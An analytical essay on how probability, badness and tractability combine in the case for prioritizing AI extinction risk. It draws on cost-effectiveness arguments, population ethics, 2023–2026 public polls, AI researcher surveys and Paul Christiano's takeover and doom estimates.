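# Probability, badness and tractability in arguments about AI risk

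## What probability, badness and tractability mean, and how they combine

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for all of humanity. The catastrophe might kill everyone or leave people alive with no say in what happens next. Whether preventing it deserves priority over other uses of money and effort depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much anyone can do about it. People who agree on whether it deserves priority may still disagree about all three.

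Someone who cares only about people now alive might prioritize AI risk because they think the danger is high. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) estimates the cost of saving a life on this view. It assumes a 10% chance of AI catastrophe this century and supposes that spending $3 billion over thirty years would reduce that chance by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%. Multiplying eight billion deaths by 10% and then by 1% gives an average of eight million lives saved, at $375 each. Global health charities that hand out malaria bednets, the usual benchmark for cost-effective giving, save a life for about $4,500.

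Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%, a figure they call highly conservative. They estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce that chance by 1% of its value, or 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms. They multiply this reduction by the number of beings they expect to live in the future, at least 10^24, so every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. If we count only people alive now and assume the catastrophe would kill all of them, the $1 billion saves an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with bednets.

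Suppose the two of them argue about the probability. If the one who cares about the living comes round to 0.1%, the price per life in that sum rises to $37,500 and the case for priority collapses. If the other comes round to 10%, nothing changes except that a strong case gets stronger. (Lifland, for what it's worth, did not think the $375 settled anything. The inputs could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, and work on farm animal welfare came out about as cheap.)

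### The formula

Probability, written *p*, is the chance that a named outcome happens by a named date, given a stated level of effort to prevent it. Researchers often share estimates of it, informally called p(doom), and often don't specify the outcome they mean. Badness, written *L* for loss, is how much worse the outcome would be than what would otherwise have happened, according to a stated moral view. Tractability, written *f*, is the fraction of *p* that a given extra effort would remove.

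The standard way to combine them is expected value, which Greaves and MacAskill define as the probability-weighted average of the values an option might result in. An action changes some of the probabilities, so its worth is the difference between the average with the action and the average without it:

value of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (change in the outcome's probability × the outcome's value)

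Now suppose there are only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The effort cuts the chance of catastrophe from *p* to (1 − *f*) × *p*, so catastrophe loses *f* × *p* of probability and the better outcome gains exactly that much. Each bit of probability that moves across gains the difference in value between the two outcomes, and that difference is *L*. So the whole sum shrinks to

value = *p* × *L* × *f*

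Here are three people with different beliefs about the same extra effort. All three measure badness in the same arbitrary units.

| Person | Probability (*p*) | Badness (*L*) | Tractability (*f*) | *p* × *L* × *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 1% | 0.2 |
| B | 2% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2 |
| C | 50% | 100 | 0.01% | 0.005 |

A and B should want the same amount done, although A thinks the catastrophe is ten times more likely. C is the most pessimistic of the three but has only one-fortieth as much reason as A or B to fund the effort, because C thinks it would barely reduce the risk. A survey that covered only probabilities would rank C as the most alarmed and B as barely worried. A survey that covered only whether the effort was worth funding might separate A and B from C, and a reader could easily mistake C for someone who thinks AI is safe. A better plan would raise C's priority, which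 would match A's if the effort removed 0.4% of the risk.

"Reduces the risk by 1%" can mean a reduction of one hundredth of the risk or of a full percentage point. Lifland took the 1% from an older estimate and could not tell which it meant. If the risk is 10%, the second reading gives a reduction ten times larger, and the cost of saving a life falls from $375 to $37.50. In the formula, *f* is always the relative reduction, and *f* × *p* is the reduction in percentage points.

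The two-outcome case also leaves out futures that are bad but better than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill worry about AI systems seizing control of the world against human wishes (an AI takeover), but also about an authoritarian government that gets superintelligence first and uses it to rule forever. Say a good future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 20 and extinction 0, and a safety measure reduces the probability of extinction by one percentage point. If all of that probability goes to the good future, the measure is worth 1. If half of it goes to the dictatorship, the measure is worth 0.6. Making AI more obedient could have this effect, since obedient AI also obeys dictators, and the measure's value can then be calculated correctly only by summing over all three outcomes.

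Not everyone accepts expected value as the right rule. It treats a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion lives as equal to saving one life for certain, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their conclusion may depend on how one treats very small probabilities. This worry applies much more strongly to arguments like B's, which depend on an enormous *L*, than to arguments like A's.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

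People who compare causes for a living mostly use a different trio. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, sets out a formal version of a scheme that the funder Coefficient Giving created. It has three ratios, and "resources" can mean money or people's working time:

- importance (or scale) = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
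- tractability (or solvability) = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Solving the whole problem of AI risk would bring *p* down to zero, and the good this would do is *p* × *L*, so importance already combines probability and badness. A and B from the table would both score 20, even though they disagree about nearly everything, and C would score 50. 80,000 Hours also combines the two when it assigns points. It gives a problem 16 points for importance if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10%, 14 for 1% and 12 for 0.1%, with two points for each factor of ten. The badness of extinction enters only through the rates used to convert between extinction risk and other measures, such as years of healthy life.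 80,000 Hours describes those rates as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements, so someone with a different moral view would need a different table.

Tractability in this scheme is the share of the problem that doubling direct effort would solve. It is close to *f*, with the added effort set equal to the effort people already make. 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to certainly solving a tenth of it. It gives ageing as an example of a huge, neglected problem that may not be worth working on yet, because many scientists think it is very hard to solve.

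Neglectedness determines how much a doubling costs. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and doubling that would remove 1% of the risk. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it removes about 0.01% of the risk. If the field already spent $10 billion, the same million would remove about a hundredth as much. Extra money is thought to achieve less in a well-funded field because people take the best opportunities first. One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that, after the first billion dollars or so, donations to reduce existential risk would do ten to a hundred times less good. Even a tenfold drop would raise the cost of saving a life from $375 to $3,750, which is close to the cost of saving one with bednets.

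It is easy to cheat with these ratios, even by accident, and *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025) describes several ways to do it. An estimator might define "AI risk] broadly when scoring importance, then count only self-described AI safety researchers when scoring neglectedness. This leaves out other work that makes AI safer, so the field seems more neglected than it is. Or the estimator might make the problem a thousand times more important by adding problems that nobody knows how to fix, then assume that tractability has dropped a hundredfold at most. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends the rule of thumb behind that assumption. The cause now looks at least ten times better, although the money would still go to the same people. Lizka also points out that a single approach may be able to solve only part of a problem. In Lizka's view, even unlimited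 money for technical alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) would not reduce the risk from rogue AI to zero.

### What badness is made of

*L* is the hardest of the three to specify, partly because it combines losses that can occur separately. Living people might die, the people who would have come after them might never exist, and humanity might lose control over its own future. Whatever follows the catastrophe, perhaps a dead planet or a civilisation of machines, also has a value of its own, good or bad.

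The deaths in a catastrophe are easy to count. Extinction, meaning the death of all human beings, would kill about eight billion people. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) notes that many people think extinction is bad for reasons beyond these deaths. Billions of people will die anyway if humanity survives, many of them horribly, but others will outlive them. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second war would kill eighty million more of the people alive today, yet Parfit thought it was many times worse than the first, and the reason has to lie in the people who would never be born.

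Greaves and MacAskill give a restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth, lasts about a million years and has ten billion lives a century. Their main estimate of 10^24 depends on some chance that people settle space or that conscious digital minds come to exist. Pessimism about survival does little to shrink these figures, since even a 50% chance that there will be no future beings only halves the expected number.

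Disempowerment is the usual word for humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. An AI takeover could end in extinction, or it could leave people alive but powerless.

AI differs most from an asteroid or a plague in what comes afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill observe that a takeover need not make the future any emptier, since a superintelligence with almost any goal would seek resources, might settle the stars to get them, and might need a very large workforce. The workers could be AIs whose lives go well or badly and matter morally. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, scanned long ago from humans and still psychologically much like us. Many people would hesitate to call that human extinction, or at least to mourn it in the same way. They may feel differently about a successor species with its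 own values that took over at our expense.

Extinction and existential catastrophe are different. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. It need not kill anyone, and extinction counts as one only if whatever follows is worth much less than what could have happened otherwise.

How much each of these losses matters depends on one's moral view, and arguments about AI rely mostly on two views. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, define the total view as the claim that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. On this view, a hundred people at wellbeing level 10 are exactly as good as two hundred at level 5. Total utilitarianism is the moral theory built on the total view. For a total utilitarian who expects future lives to be good, the eight billion deaths are a very small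 loss compared with the loss of the future. But it does not matter whose wellbeing it is, so if machines replaced us and had long and happy lives, a total utilitarian might find little to regret, or might even approve. The best-known objection to the total view is that it ranks an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with wonderful lives, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion.

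On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, which in arguments about AI mostly means those alive today. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss. The number of people now alive whom a catastrophe would kill also depends on when it happens, as another reply to Lifland pointed out. Most people now alive will die of other causes over the next century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would kill few of them.

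The future still matters on such views. Most people who hold them think it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones, which gives them strong reason to prevent a dystopia. A *Paper summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's argument adds that guiding the development of superintelligence can matter a great deal even to someone who sees no great loss in extinction, because its effects are likely to last.

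Critics of the asymmetry object that if misery counts against the future and happiness counts for nothing, a few wretched lives among billions of good ones should make extinction the better outcome, which is hard to believe. Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Suppose a world contains only Afryea, at welfare 5. Adding Beom-seok at welfare 1 is neutral on the person-affecting view, so it doesn't make the world worse. Having both at 4 is surely better than having them at 5 and 1, since welfare is more equal and the total is higher. So the world with both at 4 is not worse than the world with Afryea alone at 5, although Afryea has lost welfare and the only other change was neutral. Neutral additions can therefore offset bad things, but they can also offset good things, so a believer in the asymmetry may have trouble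 showing that survival is better than extinction too. For someone with this view, most of the part of *L* that doesn't concern people already alive has no clear sign.

### How the three depend on one another

The terms *p*, *L* and *f* often depend on one another, although the formula makes them look independent. For example, a forecaster may give a low probability because they expect governments and companies to act in time, and anyone who cites that forecast as a reason for doing nothing has misread it.

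A higher probability of extinction can also make extinction less bad. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, with nothing of value after extinction. Getting through the present century is then worth *v* ÷ *r*, because the higher the risk, the sooner a later disaster is likely to come. That is five centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% a century, and fifty at 2%. This value is *L*, and when it is multiplied by *p*, which here equals *r*, the risk cancels out. In this model, the value of the effort is therefore *f* × *v* whether the risk is high or low, and it can never exceed the value of a single century.

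The cancelling stops if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, the same effort is worth two hundred times as much as it would be if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad calls the idea that the danger is temporary the time of perils hypothesis, and thinks the evidence for it is weak. So a total utilitarian who says that AI makes this century very dangerous also needs a reason to expect later centuries to be safer. Someone who counts only people alive now doesn't need that reason, because their *L* doesn't include the far future.

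To assess *L*, we also have to decide what to compare a catastrophe with. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, points out that valuing work on a problem requires comparing what happens with and without the extra investment. For *L*, the right comparison is harder to choose. Mogensen borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a bus kills a young woman as she steps off the kerb. Had the crash not quite killed her, she might have lived only a few more weeks, in hospital, so by that comparison her death doesn't seem like much of a loss. McMahan recommends imagining that there was no bus, and Mogensen suggests imagining that whatever causes extinction is absent too.

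With AI, it isn't obvious what a world without the cause would be. We could compare a takeover with a world where advanced AI never arrives, or with one where it arrives and works as intended. Someone who expects safe AI to cure diseases and settle other planets will get a much larger *L* from the second comparison. But an effort that prevents a takeover by stopping advanced AI for good should be credited with only the smaller *L*.

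## Public polls: calling AI extinction a priority without saying how likely it is

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed.

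The sentence contains an outcome (extinction) and a verdict (priority) but no probability or date. Only the word "extinction" indicates how bad the outcome would be, and one reader can take it to mean eight billion deaths and another the loss of 10^24 future lives. "Mitigating" implies that somebody can reduce the risk, but not by how much. A and B from the earlier table, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 2%, could both sign. C, who puts it at 50% but expects extra effort to achieve almost nothing, might sign because the danger is so great or refuse because so little can be done.

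### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 about the 2023 sentence and also asked a question about probability. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience had its turn.

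Attendees answered the same questions before and after the event, and 89 of the roughly 180 completed both surveys. They estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", choosing from seven ranges that ran from under 5% to above 95%. The instruction for this question was "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." They also rated their agreement with the 2023 sentence, quoted word for word, on a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree".

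| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

Before Soares's talk, 93% of respondents agreed with the statement, but their probability estimates varied widely. Since 43% put the probability below 40%, at least 36% must have given an estimate that low and still agreed with the statement. After the talk, nearly all respondents agreed that the risk should be a priority, but their estimates were still far apart. At least half put the probability at 60% or higher and 35% put it below 40%, which leaves at most 15% between 40% and 60%.

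The priority question is only about extinction, while the probability question also covers permanent disempowerment. Someone who answered 70% might therefore have meant 65% for disempowerment and 5% for extinction.

The instruction about unimpeded companies at least fixes the level of effort, which many questions about AI risk leave open. Kestin and Soares asked only about this unimpeded case. Also asking respondents to assume strict regulation would have produced an estimate of tractability. Someone who answered 50% without regulation and 30% with it would think regulation removes two-fifths of the risk, so *f* would be 40%.

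After the talk, 29 of the 89 respondents raised their probability estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them, but two people are too few to show a trend. Confidence also rose, mostly among the newcomers. The speaker, who was also one of the survey's two authors, had argued for higher numbers, so respondents might have felt some pressure to give them.

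People who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical, and other groups have reacted to the 2023 sentence differently. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The undergraduates who didn't agree may have thought extinction unlikely, likely but hopeless to prevent, or less pressing than a pandemic. The survey question was only about agreement, so the answers don't show which. People can also agree with the sentence while thinking extinction unlikely. When AI researchers answered nearly the same probability question in 2023, without the instruction about companies, their median answer was 5%, which is fifty times the figure on which Greaves and MacAskill built their case for priority.

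### What "concern" measures

By autumn 2026 pollsters were asking Americans about AI and human survival fairly often, usually by asking how concerned they were. The most quoted figure comes from a poll published on 30 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 73% said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), and a quarter said they were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

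People's concern depends on both how likely and how bad they think extinction is, and the answers don't separate the two. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who puts it at 30% can be "not so concerned" because they are very old or have given up worrying about it. The words "could potentially" make it even easier to report concern, since people can be concerned that something could potentially happen while fully expecting that it won't. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to be people who believe there is a risk. The wording can't support much more than that, and some of these people may think the risk is only one in a thousand.

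Fewer people seem to express concern when the question is worded more strongly. When YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That is 32 points lower than Quinnipiac's figure for AI, though it should be at least as high, since anyone who fears that AI will end the human race fears that a technology will. The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

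It is also unclear which threat to survival respondents had in mind. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot. A measure that stops terrorists from using AI might do nothing about an AI system that acts on its own, so the threats people had in mind could require different policies even if everyone in the 73% had the same *p* and *L*.

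Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Liberals may now think the catastrophe is more likely, or AI may have become a partisan subject, so that expressing concern about it is partly a way of taking sides.

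One September poll did ask how large the risk was. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". These answers are closer to probabilities than expressions of concern are, but "moderate" might mean 2% to one person and 30% to another, and "significant" can describe either how likely a risk is or how much it matters.

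In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. So at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity but didn't choose a pause. Some of them may disagree with supporters of a pause about whether the benefits are worth the risk, and others about whether a pause would work.

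Answers about the pace of AI are even weaker evidence of how likely people think extinction is. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Someone can say "too fast" because they fear for their job or dislike data centres. The survey also asked how important various goals were for the government, and respondents could call as many important as they liked. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers.

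The finding that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly looks solid. In a February 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center found that 63% chose "too quickly", even with a "not sure" option, which 16% took (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Another 19% chose "about the right pace" and only 2% "too slowly". Majorities in both parties share the concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the AP-NORC figure at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

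Questions that make people choose between safety and something else they value tell us more about priority. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% in the same poll put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. But 25% of respondents had little or no concern about human survival, so at least 11% must have supported the standards despite having little or no such concern. They presumably had other dangers in mind. The 86% is therefore good evidence that a safety law would be popular, but weak evidence about extinction.

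### How bad people think extinction would be

None of these polls isolates badness. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, did so by leaving probability out altogether. Their experiments, with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and the University of Oxford's students, adapted Parfit's comparison of a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. Participants read about three outcomes:

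- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 100% of it

They ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and 100% dead last, as most did, were then asked whether the gap in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first gap, since with eight billion people alive it amounts to 6.4 billion deaths and the second to 1.6 billion. Anyone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second gap, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

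Only 23% of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. Four other groups saw altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. The third version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In the last, participants read that if humanity survived, it would go on for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". The percentages below are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

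| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Every increase over the standard version was statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. The share of Oxford students who found extinction uniquely bad was 37% in the standard version and 77% when the future was wonderful. The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 in that group who ranked the standard outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

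The usual answer limits *L*. If the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead is greater than the gap between 80% dead and extinction, then extinction is less than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of future lives, it would be more than a hundred trillion times as bad, assuming that humanity would otherwise recover fully. If a government had to choose between taking one percentage point off the chance that AI kills everyone and two points off the chance of a nuclear war that kills 80%, three-quarters of the British participants should want it to work on the war, while a total utilitarian should want it to work on AI. Both could have agreed with the 2023 statement, which also lists nuclear war.

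People may not hold the standard view firmly, since a reminder a few sentences long doubled the minority who rejected it. Schubert and colleagues suspect that many participants hadn't thought about the long term, and that more of them would find extinction uniquely bad on reflection. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were already somewhat more likely to see it that way. These results are suggestive, but the reminder gave only reasons to reject the standard view. A paragraph about what 6.4 billion deaths would be like might have had the opposite effect.

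The figures for a wonderful future also depend on an outcome that few people expect. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how good the world would be if humanity survived. The average answer was 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as now and 7 meant much better. The wonderful-future version of the experiment also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which need not be true if AI systems outlive us.

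### Agreeing and ranking

The same 183 Americans rated how important it was to fund work to prevent human extinction compared with other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security. The average was 5.43 out of 7, where 4 meant equally important. Nobody had told them how likely extinction was or what the work would achieve, so they were in much the same position as readers of the 2023 statement.

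Poll results look different when people can name only a few priorities. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% of all voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and listed AI, so most of the voters who listed it had some reason other than thinking extinction likely.

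One explanation is that these voters don't care. Some may have ticked "likely" without much thought, or may expect extinction to be centuries away. Others may care a great deal but see no point in voting on it. Labow reports that when AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the government and the companies both look useless, *f* is close to zero, and it makes sense to vote on another issue, such as the price of groceries. But these were different samples, so nobody knows whether the voters who expect extinction are the ones who have given up on politicians.

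A politician can learn a lot from such polls about whether a safety law would be popular. They are much less useful for deciding how much attention the risk deserves, or for predicting how opinion would respond to evidence. Two people might both call extinction a priority, one because it seems so likely and the other because trillions of lives are at stake. If new research showed that extinction was unlikely, the first might change their mind and the second might not.

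## Surveys of AI researchers: one probability for several different outcomes

Kestin and Soares adapted the probability question for their Harvard audience from a survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for taking part. About 18,500 emails arrived, and 2,778 people answered. When the results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), journalists reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

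But every question the researchers were asked about extinction also covered other outcomes. As at Harvard, one question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The main version was about "future AI advances" causing this outcome. Another was about a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a limit of 100 years to the main version. Nearly everyone also answered a separate question, in which they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

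| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, even though the second row describes a narrower event. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the same two questions produced the same two medians in 2022. Perhaps a catastrophe seems more plausible once someone has described how it would happen.

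The main version's mean (16.2%) is more than three times its median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. The mean is the right value of *p* for a reader who trusts every respondent equally and averages their probabilities. The median is only the middle researcher's answer, and it would still be 5% if everyone above the middle had answered 99%.

These figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace promised the results "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. AI has changed a lot since 2023, when the combined forecast gave it an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years. By October 2026 OpenAI was publishing a collection of manuscripts on AI's progress in mathematics, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites.

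Researchers' probabilities of catastrophe did not rise between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The medians for extinction or disempowerment stayed the same, and the mean for "extremely bad" effects fell from 14% to 9%.

### Extinction, or something as bad

Suppose AI systems take permanent charge of the world, keep everybody healthy and rich, and never again let a human decide anything important. Whether that is "similarly" severe to everyone dying depends on what one thinks is bad about extinction and about losing control, so knowledge about AI cannot settle it.

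Two researchers could agree completely about what will happen and still give different answers. Both might give extinction a 4% chance and comfortable powerlessness a 16% chance. If the first thinks humanity's control over its future is what matters, they would count both outcomes and answer 20%. If the second thinks the deaths are what matter, they would answer 4%. A reader of the results would think the two disagree about *p*, but they disagree only about *L*.

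The problem gets worse if someone multiplies the answer by their own estimate of how bad the outcome would be. With eight billion people alive, a 20% chance of extinction means 1.6 billion expected deaths. But the first researcher's 20% implies only 320 million, because four-fifths of it is for a future in which nobody is killed.

"Severe" could also describe how completely people lose power, a reading that involves less moral judgement. The comfortable future would then count as severe for every respondent. Respondents couldn't tell which reading Grace and colleagues intended, and the published answers don't show which one respondents chose.

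Grace explained in the FAQ that the survey covered more than extinction because the researchers running it were interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. Grace conceded that this leaves it unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but thought there was some evidence that the share is low. Grace's evidence was that some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and that AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction.

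The "extremely bad" question has a similar problem. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace guessed from the similar medians that many respondents had disasters on the scale of extinction in mind. That may be right, but the means in 2023 were quite different: 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, even though "extremely bad" sounds like the broader category. Respondents who thought disempowerment was bad but not catastrophic may have put it under the next category, "on balance bad". Or respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had four others to fill in.

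### Christiano's several answers

Paul Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. In April 2023 he published separate probabilities for separate outcomes because he was tired of the confusion about what he believed. "Powerful AI" below means AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows how the probabilities fit together.

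| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from deaths without one, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

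Christiano could honestly have given 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom) that spring. The first two figures are close only by coincidence, since about half the probability of each outcome comes from scenarios in which the other doesn't happen. Of the 46%, 26 percentage points are for outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Christiano's answer to the researchers' survey question would have depended on which outcomes he counted. He gave a 20% probability that most people would die, but by "most" he meant more than half, so his answer for extinction alone would have been lower. If he had counted every takeover as severe disempowerment and the other mass deaths as extinction, he would have answered 31%. Adding dystopias and other permanent mistakes would have raised his answer to 46%.

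Christiano said his figures had half a significant digit and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. So the difference between 20% and 22% means nothing. The difference between 20% and 46% does mean something, however rough the figures, because the larger one covers additional ways for things to go wrong. (All of them allow for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster, and he gave higher ones for a world that made none.)

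Others have conflated these outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces a list of expert estimates with a sentence about extinction risk and lists Christiano at 46%, more than twice the chance he gave to most people dying. The same passage reports the survey's 14.4% mean as the risk of extinction within 100 years, although the survey question also covered disempowerment. The paper warns soon afterwards that definitions of "doom" vary, but its list ranks people who were answering different questions.

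The number of people who would die in a takeover is a separate question, and even people who take the danger very seriously don't assume that everyone would. Christiano's figures imply that roughly half of takeovers kill most of humanity. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks a takeover probably wouldn't kill everyone, though it plausibly could, and that it would have a high probability of killing billions. Greenblatt also expects it to end human control of the future, which he thinks is likely to be extremely bad in itself. One person who replied to Christiano's post expected many humans to live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers, which brought the chance of everyone dying down from about 30% to between 15% and 20%.

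Christiano thinks survival depends mainly on whether the AI systems care about humans even a little. But he said it makes little difference to his own priorities whether the chance that we all literally die is 10%, 50% or 90%, because a world run by AI systems that don't care much about people looks bad for people anyway. The chance matters much more to someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive, because a takeover that spares everybody contributes nothing to *L*. For them, lowering the estimate from 90% to 10% would cut the value of preventing takeovers by a factor of nine, if nobody died in the other takeovers.

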